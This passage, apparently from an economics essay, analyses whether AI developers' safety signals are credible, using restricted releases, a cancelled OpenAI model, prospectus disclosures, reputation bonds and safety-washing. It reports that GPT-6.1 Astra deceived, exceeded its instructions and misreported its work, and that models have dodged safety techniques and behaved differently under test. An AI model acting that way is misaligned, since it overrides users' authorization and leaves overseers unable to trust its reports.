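Software makers can confirm whether the flaws that Mythos Preview found are real. If they are, the danger was real too, but that doesn't establish why Anthropic held the model back. Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence of its motive. According to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations and still offers the latest Mythos model only to vetted users. By then a restricted model was no longer much of a novelty, so publicity is a less convincing explanation for keeping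 the restriction than for starting it.

Anthropic was less cautious when the US government imposed the restriction. On June 12 the government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't practically check nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that the capability that prompted it was widely available from other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That could be consistent with its April position, since rivals had had two months to catch up. Still, a developer has a reason to stress a danger when it has chosen a restriction and to play the danger down when it is fighting one, so customers should discount both kinds of statement a little.

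### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model was a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI found high levels of deception in the new model and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on "scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

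OpenAI's loss from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was limited. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a note on the Wall Street Journal's original story, adds that the company planned to use the same base model for further research. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra fifty days after the cancellation. If GPT-6.1 Astra would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an improved model, and they could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

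OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers notice when a model working on their files exceeds its permissions, and they may eventually notice when it misreports what it has done, so a developer that cared only about sales might well have fixed those faults before launch. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because existing subscribers were using its Astra models so heavily. The successor eased the shortage. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra.

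Politics also favored the cancellation. OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company signed the White House accord the day after it confirmed the cancellation. But the news broke on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference, when the company would presumably have preferred to talk about new products.

Outsiders can infer that OpenAI's tests could find these faults and that somebody could stop a planned launch. Customers normally can't observe these parts of a release decision. But outsiders don't know how bad the results were, or whether OpenAI would have stopped the launch without another good model to sell. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Kate Devlin of King's College London, who saw the episode as a reminder that technology companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe.

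### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to the Atlas Daily news digest *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Hours later OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the department's classified networks, on terms that the digest describes as leaving broad room for military use.

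Anthropic's losses kept growing after that. A national security directive of June 5 told agencies to drop any AI supplier that restricts what officials may do with its models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says some policy experts consider the directive a response to this dispute. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on September 3. In October Anthropic was still contesting the supply chain label in court.

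The usual rival explanations for withholding a model are less plausible for refusing a contract. Turning down a contract doesn't advertise how powerful a model is, and there is no sign that Anthropic did it to save chips. It may have wanted to please employees and customers who dislike military work, or feared the blame if an autonomous weapon malfunctioned. It may also have expected the department to give way. If so, it had not knowingly accepted a penalty this large, and the size of the penalty reveals little about the company. Anthropic's conduct after the penalty was known reveals more, because it fought the label in court while the ban continued.

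The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a serious loss to keep certain limits on how people use its models, but customers can already read those limits in the terms of service. It is much weaker evidence of how well the company monitors its internal systems or guards its weights. It is also an unreliable guide to how firmly Anthropic holds its other principles, since the company dropped its general promise to pause at around the same time. OpenAI's decision to take the contract is equally weak evidence that its testing or security is careless.

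### Evidence that would separate caution from marketing

The announcement of a restricted release seldom settles the developer's motive, but other facts can help.

| What to find out | Suggests caution | Suggests another motive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | The developer had enough chips to sell the model widely | It was already turning customers away |
| Release rule | It set conditions in advance and waited until it met them | It waited for more chips or better publicity |
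| Choice of users | It chose those with the most to protect, including some who couldn't pay | It chose the largest prospective customers |
| Stated problem | A fault that makes the model less attractive | An ability that makes the model more attractive |
| Duration | The restriction continues after press interest fades | The restriction ends when it stops attracting interest |
| Who decided | The developer acted freely | A government asked for the restriction |

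The last row already matters in practice. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release and wanted to approve access customer by customer. A customer might have taken the limited release for caution, but complying with such a request shows little about what a developer would have done on its own.

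Some of these clues are ambiguous. A developer that releases its model as soon as a rival has a similar one may be chasing sales, or it may believe that withholding the model no longer protects anyone. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know what rule the developer had set before the rival's launch.

Suppose a careful developer restricts a dangerous model 80% of the time, while a careless one does so 40% of the time because it wants publicity or lacks chips. If buyers initially think the two types are equally likely, a restriction should raise their estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to 67%. Now suppose they learn that the developer had plenty of chips and attracted little attention. If a careless developer in that position would restrict its model only 10% of the time, and a careful one still would 80% of the time, their estimate should rise to 89%.

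Individual customers cannot establish these facts, but embedded evaluators could if the developer let them compare the dates of its internal decisions with its forecasts of chip supply. They could then report whether the developer had enough capacity and whether it had set its release conditions in advance, without publishing the forecasts.

### Whether a warning is costly

Developers also warn the public about their own technology. These warnings resemble cheap talk in that they bind nobody and outsiders often can't check them. But cheap talk also costs the speaker nothing, and whether that is true of a warning depends on who hears it.

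*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus warned investors about the risks of its public positions on AI regulation and safety. The company wrote that these positions could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and listed possible investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and obstacles to visas for its staff. President Trump had mocked Dario Amodei as a "perfect little angel" the month before. Anthropic nevertheless said that it expected to keep speaking out.

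The prospectus is weaker evidence than it might seem. Companies that sell shares list every serious risk they can think of, partly because investors may sue over one they left out. Anthropic's troubles in Washington also have several causes, including the contract it refused, so it's hard to say how much its warnings alone have hurt the company.

Warnings can also create legal trouble. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs cite company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity, according to the trade publication Claims Journal. Meta is a defendant even though Mark Zuckerberg has dismissed the need for a coordinated slowdown. If one executive's warning exposes every developer to a lawsuit, the legal risk does little to distinguish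 that executive's company from the others.

Political backlash has a similar defect as a signal, because a careful developer and a careless one would face much the same backlash for the same warning. Liability for an accident could work better. Suppose a court would add $1 billion to the damages if a developer had publicly acknowledged a danger and then failed to guard against it. With the accident rates used earlier, 0.5% and 2% a year, a warning would add at most $5 million to the careful developer's expected yearly costs and up to $20 million to the careless one's. The careful developer might also avoid the extra damages by showing what precautions it took. All of this depends on courts treating warnings that way, which is far from settled.

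A developer that accepts these costs also gains attention and may look more capable, since a model that could shut down a power grid could presumably also repair a company's software. OpenAI both warned about GPT-6 Astra and promoted it at launch. It said that the model was its first to cross its "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and it initially limited access to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and suggested that people might come to see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

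Warnings that make a product sound worse are more credible than warnings that make it sound powerful. Jain's explanation that GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions and misreported its work is unlikely to have attracted any subscribers. A vague statement that AI might end civilization puts fewer sales at risk, because it doesn't give customers a reason to prefer another company's model.

### Why rivals discount warnings

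Competitors also have reason to doubt a developer's warning, because the developer benefits if it persuades them to slow down. The 2026 paper *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyzes this problem using a model of two competing AI laboratories. Each has a private system that gives it evidence of an approaching danger, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

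The model has two main results. The first is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's past keeps holding it in place after conditions have changed. Because the laboratories fear losing their position in the race, they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling warnings then fail to produce coordinated action. The second result is that a laboratory that shares only its most alarming evidence, to make a warning sound more severe, can destroy the other laboratory's trust in whatever it shares.

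An example with numbers that are not from the paper shows why suspicion is so damaging. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A laboratory always warns its rival of a real danger, but also gives a false warning half the time when there is none. After hearing a warning, the rival should put the chance of real danger at 33%. If the rival could check the evidence and reject 80% of false warnings, a warning that passed the check would raise that chance to 71%. If the safety project is so expensive that the rival wants to be 90% sure, the rival would have to catch more than 94% of false warnings.

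This agrees with the paper's conclusion that a warning is most credible when rivals can nearly verify the evidence. The sender would therefore have to share its tests, not just a summary, and perhaps let the rival run them on the model. It will hesitate to do so for the same competitive reasons that made the rival suspicious. The paper also proposes a procedure for scoring early warnings, based on a published argument about whether a model might scheme against its developers.

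Even an accident might not persuade competitors to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In this model, a limited disaster can convince the players that the danger is greater than they thought without reducing the pressure to deploy first, and under some conditions it speeds the race up. A disaster slows the race only if it is bad enough to bring in new rules that change what the players stand to gain, such as liability for the harm they cause.

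A developer that slows down after a warning also needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) calculates what one of two firms gains by secretly returning to full speed. If both agreed to work at a fraction *g* of full speed, and the other firm takes time *L* to notice, the cheat builds up a lasting lead of

*L* × (1 − *g*)

If both firms agree to work at half speed and cheating takes six months to detect, a firm that cheats gains three months. If an embedded evaluator cuts the delay to one month, the gain falls to about two weeks, which makes cheating less attractive. The paper also finds that both firms racing remains a possible equilibrium however short the delay, so better detection does not guarantee restraint.

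*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Rivals and customers find such a pause harder to assess than a cancelled product launch, because they cannot see which runs stopped or for how long. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's computing records could confirm the dates of the pause and report whether the chips sat idle or were used for another model.

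## How customers and investors respond to safety signals

The examples so far assume that buyers pay 40 more per sale for a service they believe to be careful, but that figure is invented. If the real one is close to zero and investors don't care about safety either, careful developers have no commercial reason to send even a convincing signal, such as a pause that an outside evaluator has confirmed.

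### What customers pay for

Researchers can estimate what people would pay for one feature of a service by running a choice experiment. They show each participant pairs of imaginary subscriptions that differ in price and several features, and ask which one they would choose. Because the researchers vary the features at random, they can work out how much each feature adds to a subscription's appeal and how much each extra dollar reduces it. If adding an audit attracts as many people as cutting the price by $3 a month, the audit is worth roughly $3 a month to them.

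Economists have run several experiments of this kind on AI assistants, but none seems to have isolated the effect of safety that customers cannot observe. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta asked 1,989 Americans about five uses, from administrative help to romance, and found that privacy and personalization changed demand. An experiment in May 2026 varied price, usage limits, accuracy, data storage, the type of task and the number of images a subscriber could generate. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* examines whether Americans would switch from private providers to a public one.

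The most encouraging result comes from a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants, who valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month. Customers can hardly check who reads their conversations, so they are evidently willing to pay for a quality they have to take on trust. They may be less willing to pay for protecting model weights, because much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on strangers, whereas a breach of privacy hurts the customers themselves.

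The same survey suggests that trust depends little on safety work that users cannot see. People who used both Claude and a rival ranked Claude as more trustworthy, whichever rival it was. Claude also had by far the largest gap in trust between its users and everyone else. Either people came to trust Claude by using it, in which case they were judging the content and manner of its answers, or people who already trusted it chose to use it. Despite this trust, only 7% named Claude as their main assistant, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Claude was used more for coding, where it handled a third of tasks.

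The missing experiment would offer two plans with the same price, accuracy and privacy terms. Only one plan's developer would have passed a thorough audit of its weight security and internal monitoring. Participants would have to believe that they would notice no difference when using the plans. Otherwise they might take the audit as a sign of better answers, and the researchers would overestimate demand for safety. People also tend to spend imaginary money more freely than their own, so an experiment with real subscriptions would be more convincing.

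Sales figures combine the effects of all these motives. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this disappointing by the company's standards and blamed customers' dislike of several Opus models, problems with data retention in Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers were responding mainly to things they could see. That doesn't prove they ignore safety, since Anthropic might have grown more slowly without its reputation for safety.

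Businesses have more reason than individuals to care about safety and are better able to check it. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, describes trust and predictability as what Anthropic really sells, and names banks, insurers and drugmakers among its largest clients. But a bank that says it trusts a model may mean only that the model seldom makes mistakes with its files. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could even drive some businesses away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

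It is much clearer that voters want safety rules than that customers want safe suppliers. In a June 2026 poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation by 78% to 14%. The institute campaigns for such rules, and its questions were about policy, so the poll doesn't show what anyone would pay for safety.

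A person can sensibly vote to require a precaution that they would refuse to buy on their own. In the earlier externality example, a customer who paid alone for safety work that mainly protected strangers would lose 15. Under a rule that applied to everyone, the same customer would still pay but would also benefit from the precautions that other people's suppliers take. Low demand for safe products would therefore be a poor guide to how much people value safety.

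### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Demand may also be weak because customers have no signal they can read. Researchers have measured what happened when Los Angeles County gave diners one in 1998, by introducing window cards that showed the hygiene grade from a restaurant's latest inspection. Inspectors had graded restaurants before, but diners seldom saw the results.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene before hygiene grade cards were introduced. Afterwards, an A grade raised revenue by about 5%, and inspection scores also rose by about 5%. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the program began to 83% by 2003. Diners had evidently cared about clean kitchens but had no convenient way to find them. AI customers could likewise care about safety but have no convenient way to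 identify safer products.

The cards' effect on health is less certain. Jin and Leslie found that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader rejected this result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) because the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. In their reply (2019), Jin and Leslie defended their comparison with the whole of California, but conceded that the decline was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. The dispute matters for AI because companies can raise their scores without reducing the harm that a grade is meant to measure. Leslie warned in an article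 from Stanford's business school (2005) that health insurers might pursue a good grade even if its criteria were poor.

The result may also not apply to AI developers for more practical reasons. Restaurants are easier to inspect, because an inspector can look into a refrigerator, and the county made about 75,000 inspections in 2003, many of them unannounced. Only a few teams can assess a frontier developer, and each assessment takes weeks or months. A diner who sees a C can also walk to the next restaurant, but a hospital that has built its records system around one model may need a year to replace it. Finally, diners avoid dirty kitchens to protect their own health, while the harm from an unsafe model may fall on people other than the customer.

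Restaurants had reputations to protect before hygiene grade cards were introduced. In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), Jin and Leslie found that chain membership gave restaurants a reason to keep clean, and that repeat customers strengthened this incentive. But franchised branches tended to exploit the reputation the rest of the chain had built. The cards still improved hygiene significantly, so reputation alone had left many kitchens dirtier than they could have been.

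### Reputation as a bond

Reputation may be the main reason a developer would keep up safety work that nobody inspects. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) argued that a firm keeps its promise only if it would gain less by cheating than it would lose in future profits if customers found out and left. The firm earns those profits because customers who trust it pay more than its product costs to make. The profits act as a bond, like a deposit that a tenant forfeits by wrecking the apartment.

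When customers may fail to notice the cheating, this becomes the earlier condition for keeping a promise, *d* × *L* ≥ *C*. The cost *C* is now *s*, what the developer saves by dropping its safety work for a year. The loss *L* is *m*/*r*, the value today of a yearly profit *m* on the customer at a yearly interest rate *r*. The developer stays careful if

*d* × *m* / *r* ≥ *s*, or *m* ≥ *r* × *s* / *d*

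In the running example, the careful service costs 85 to supply and the careless one 50, so cheating saves 35. Buyers value the careful service at 100, so the profit on it is at most 15. The table uses an interest rate of 10%.

| Chance that customers find out within a year | Profit needed to keep the developer careful | Would buyers pay that much? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | Yes |
| 50% | 7 | Yes |
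| 25% | 14 | Yes, barely |
| 10% | 35 | No |
| 2% | 175 | No |

The first row represents a problem customers notice at once, such as a rude help-desk model. The last represents careless monitoring that only an accident reveals, at the 2% yearly rate used earlier for a careless developer. Even 175 is too low, because careful developers sometimes have accidents and customers may punish them too. With the careful developer's accident rate of 0.5%, the profit needed rises to 245, on a service that buyers value at 100.

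Late discovery weakens the bond even when discovery is certain. If customers always found out after three years, the developer would need a profit of 11.6 to stay careful. If they found out after four, it would need 16.2, which is more than buyers would pay. A developer that expects to lose its customers soon anyway to a rival with a better model has even less to protect.

Another weakness appears in catastrophes, because owners cannot lose more than their company is worth. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would escape most of the cost. Insurance would not cover the rest. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If governments responded to one developer's disaster by shutting down the whole industry, careful developers would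 lose their bonds too. The very worst accidents might also leave no customers alive to punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere.

A very valuable company's market value acts as a large bond against smaller failures. Suppose the discovery of poor monitoring would cut the value of a $1.5 trillion developer by 5%, or $75 billion. Reducing the yearly chance of such a discovery from 2% to 0.5% would then be worth about $1.1 billion a year to its owners, enough to pay for a lot of safety work. But the developer would naturally choose work that prevents embarrassing discoveries, which may not be the work that prevents the most harm.

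Advertising is also a stronger signal in Klein and Leffler's argument than in the earlier analysis of burning money. A developer that cheats loses the money it spent building its brand if customers leave. A data center adds less to that loss, because the developer can sell it or rent it out. But a brand built on safety is at risk only if customers can discover that the safety work is missing, so advertising still works as a signal only if somebody checks.

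Minimum standards make the bond more effective by reducing what a developer can save by cheating. In the earlier example, an audit enforced basic safety work, so the cheapest service a developer could provide cost 63, and cheating saved 22 instead of 35. With a profit of 15, a 15% yearly chance of discovery is then enough to keep a developer careful, compared with 23% without the audit.

### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

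A company selling shares to the American public for the first time must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to it. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic suggested that businesses might choose it partly for its "safety-focused positioning", but also warned that its precautions could slow it down against rivals. Gadinis quotes the founders' letter, in which they describe the company holding back its most capable model, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Safety could both attract customers and hold the company back, and an investor would want to know which effect is larger.

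Readers disagreed about how frank the document was. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely for years, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company.

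If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's own managers may expect investors to dislike expensive precautions, though its lawyers could equally have preferred dry language. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. This focus is expected because a prospectus is legally meant to inform investors, but it is another reason not to treat one as a full account of a developer's safety.

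When SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sold shares in June, it presented some of the less restrained features of xAI's chatbot, Grok, as selling points. Gadinis quotes its description of the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as "intended to provide users with greater flexibility and control". He connects the difference from Anthropic to how the two companies make money. xAI relies heavily on advertising, so it needs people to keep talking to Grok, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and has pledged to keep advertising out of Claude.

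SpaceX also listed the same features as risks, as PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reported. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) adds that the company expected the spicy mode to increase the risk of reputational harm and misinformation. The Reuters reporters Satter, Wang and Dastin found a warning that the company might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's technology. In its amended filing (*S-1/A*), SpaceX warned that someone might steal its model weights and admitted that it had few AI customers compared with some competitors.

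The two companies therefore advertised very different attitudes to safety but disclosed some similar dangers. Investors did not obviously punish SpaceX for its attitude, since it raised $75 billion. But SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so that sum is very weak evidence of what investors thought of Grok. SOC Investment Group did challenge how the filing treated xAI, but the part of its letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* was about the accounting question of whether SpaceX should have tested xAI's assets for a loss in value.

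### The price of Anthropic's shares

Anthropic went public five months later. On November 18, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the planned range as $70 to $78. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares.

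Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors bought the shares even though the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust keep control of the company. They may have valued those arrangements, or put up with them for a stake in a fast-growing company.

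Anthropic's share price cannot show how much investors valued safety alone, because there was no otherwise identical company that had neglected safety to compare it with. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview with the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes from before the offering, suggests what else affected the price. Rolfes wanted to know whether the company could turn a surge in use into lasting revenue, raise its profit margin from an estimated 44% to 70%, keep its customers, and pay for the chips behind each new model. He considered models going rogue a real investment risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of trust. But he told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow releases or limit what Anthropic could earn from its best models.

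Safety can therefore raise or lower the price. If investors thought that Anthropic's reputation for safety would bring in business worth $200 billion and that its precautions would lose it $150 billion in sales, safety would add $50 billion to the company's value, about 3% of the total. If the two figures were reversed, safety would subtract the same amount. A price of $83 is compatible with both views, given how widely investors' revenue forecasts must differ.

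Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists could measure how the price responds to news about safety. In an event study, they estimate how much the shares would have moved that day given the movement of the whole market, and attribute the rest to the news. At $97 a share, Anthropic is worth about $1.75 trillion. If its shares typically move by 3% a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market, that is over $50 billion of noise, and an event study could not detect the effect of a safety report that changed the company's value by $10 billion.

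Averaging investors' reactions over many events would reduce the noise, but little news concerns safety alone. When an evaluator reports that a model can evade its monitors, investors learn both that the monitoring is weak and that the model is very capable. The cleanest evidence might come from an incident that exposed bad security in a part of the company unrelated to its products, but investors may not learn of such an incident until years later.

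### When securities law makes talk costly

A developer that sells shares takes on legal risks that a private company talking to customers largely avoids. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated a material fact or was misleading because it left something out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. For claims made elsewhere, such as in an interview, investors generally have to show that the speaker lied or was reckless.

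The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for these claims in advance, and Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged its accuracy or adequacy. The threat of a later lawsuit therefore has to deter false claims, and it can satisfy Spence's condition. Suppose a developer can raise the value of its shares by $2 billion by stating that it monitors every internal use of its models. If the statement is true, the developer has little to fear from a lawsuit. A careless developer, whose statement would be false, would have to pay $10 billion if investors found out, so it would avoid the claim if it thought the chance of discovery was above 20%.

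American courts generally dismiss investors' claims over vague praise, known as puffery, on the ground that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A developer can therefore probably write "We take safety extremely seriously" with little legal risk, whereas "Our monitors read every internal conversation within an hour" is precise enough to be proven false and could create liability if it is. An investor comparing two prospectuses can learn more from what each company is willing to state as fact than from how enthusiastically it describes its commitment to safety.

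A warning in a prospectus, even one about human extinction, is weak evidence that an AI developer is careful, because it protects careful and careless developers alike. Investors who read that a model might cause a disaster will find it hard to argue later that the company hid the danger. A 1995 federal law shields many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. It doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts often reach a similar result there by reading the forecast and the warning together.

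The protection has a limit, because a company can still mislead investors by describing a danger as merely possible when it has already happened. If thieves had copied a developer's weights in August, the developer could not safely write in October that thieves might do so. This pushes developers to admit existing problems, which makes some passages more informative. Gadinis notes Anthropic's admissions that its monitoring does not cover all deployments of its models and that the models have behaved differently when they detected a test. An investor can treat these admissions as facts about the company and ask its rivals whether they have the same gaps.

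Time limits weaken the deterrent for the failures that take longest to surface. Investors must bring a Section 11 claim within a year of discovering the problem, and no later than three years after the offering. If poor monitoring at Anthropic in 2026 caused an accident in 2030, investors who bought shares in November would be too late to sue over the prospectus, but they would have up to five years to sue over a deliberate or reckless falsehood. In either case they could recover only their losses on the shares, so the company would owe nothing under these laws for a false claim that endangered other people without affecting the share price.

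In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 in penalties over claims about AI that the SEC found to be false or misleading. Those cases mainly concerned whether the firms used AI as they had described, which is much easier to establish than whether a developer's safety work is any good. The penalties would also be tiny for a company worth a trillion dollars.

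Boeing's 737 MAX is a closer example of safety that customers and investors cannot see. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million over its statements about the aircraft, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. After the first of two crashes that together killed 346 people, the company had assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. According to the SEC, Boeing already knew from an internal review that part of the flight control system posed a safety problem. Investigators could compare the public statement with that review because Boeing's engineers had done one and kept a record of it.

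An AI developer that never investigated its own monitoring would leave a court much less evidence to find. Outside evaluators and auditors can provide evidence by recording what they told the managers and when. Investors can then compare that record with the prospectus, and the developer has more reason to expect that a false claim would be exposed.

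## Whether safety signaling turns into safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting an image of safety that a developer's work does not support. If customers and investors reward the image, every developer has a reason to produce it, including those that have neglected the work. In the 737 MAX case, investigators could compare one public statement with one internal review. But a developer can also mislead customers with statements that are each true, or with claims that nobody inside the company has checked.

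### What counts as safety-washing

The term "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing". Ren and colleagues used it more narrowly, for passing off gains in capability as progress on safety. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) applies a related term, "ethics-washing", to companies that treat ethics as a reputational asset rather than a constraint.

A developer might say that its monitors read everything its models do inside the company when they actually read 60% of it. If a logging fault hid the gap and the developer corrects the statement once it finds the fault, it made an honest error. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* warns against assuming bad intentions behind every misleading signal, because the sender may have had no particular intention.

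A developer might truthfully say that its monitors read every conversation employees have with the model, without mentioning that they don't cover the coding agents that do most of the work. Every company chooses what to publish, so this kind of selective disclosure is safety-washing only if the missing facts would change a sensible customer's conclusion. A developer that monitored everything in January but cut back in June to save money has broken a promise. It starts safety-washing if it still advertises full coverage in July.

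Safety-washing is clearest when a developer's managers repeat a safety claim that they know doesn't match the company's practices, or that they have deliberately avoided checking. Outsiders seldom know what the managers knew, so they can learn more from what the developer does after someone points out the mismatch.

How often a company mentions safety is weak evidence of safety-washing. Wilfley and colleagues searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found that "safe" and related words appeared 13 times in 2016 and 687 times in 2024. Only 16 of the articles mentioned ethics in any form. OpenAI clearly prefers the language of safety to that of ethics, but the increase may partly reflect that it published more and had more dangerous products to write about. To show safety-washing, researchers would have to compare what OpenAI says about safety with the safety work it does.

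### The argument that signals lose their meaning

The worry about safety signals in general can be set out in four steps.

1. Customers or investors reward developers that look safe.
2. Looking safe without doing the work becomes cheaper.
3. Customers and investors cannot tell the imitation from the real thing.
4. More careless developers therefore imitate the signal, until it no longer shows who is careful.

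Nobody has shown that customers pay much for safety they cannot observe, so the first step of the argument is uncertain. If customers pay nothing for it, careless developers won't bother to imitate careful ones.

How much the second step matters depends on how far the cost of imitation falls. In the inspection example with half the developers careful, buyers paid 100 with the signal and 60 without it. Imitating the signal would have cost a careless developer 50 and gained it only 40, so none did. If the cost fell to 41, careless developers still would not imitate it.

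If imitation costs 30, some careless developers will try it. Each one that does makes the signal less convincing, so the price falls. When a share *x* of careless developers imitates, buyers pay

60 + 40 / (1 + *x*)

for a service with the signal. Imitation stops being worthwhile when the premium, 40 / (1 + *x*), has fallen to 30, which happens when a third of careless developers imitate. The price is then 90. If imitation costs less than 20, all of them imitate. The last row of the table assumes that whatever made imitation cheap has also cut the careful developer's own cost, from 10 to 5.

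| Cost of imitation | Careless developers that imitate | Price with the signal | Chance that a developer sending it is careful | Careful developer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 100 | 100% | 5 |
| 30 | A third | 90 | 75% | −5 |
| 10 | All | 80 | 50% | −10 |

A signal can therefore fail while it is still mostly accurate. In the second row, it is right three times out of four, but careful developers, which pay 85 to supply the service, lose money. In the last row, they lose 10 per sale, twice what they would lose if nobody signaled. As before, no careful developer would gain by being the only one to stop signaling.

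### How AI makes imitation cheaper

A language model can draft a plausible safety framework or fill in a bank's security questionnaire in minutes. This saves a careful developer some typing, but it also lets a careless one describe safety practices it doesn't have. Two papers from 2026 analyze what happens when people can buy this kind of help. Both are about workers proving their ability, but the reasoning applies fairly well to AI developers.

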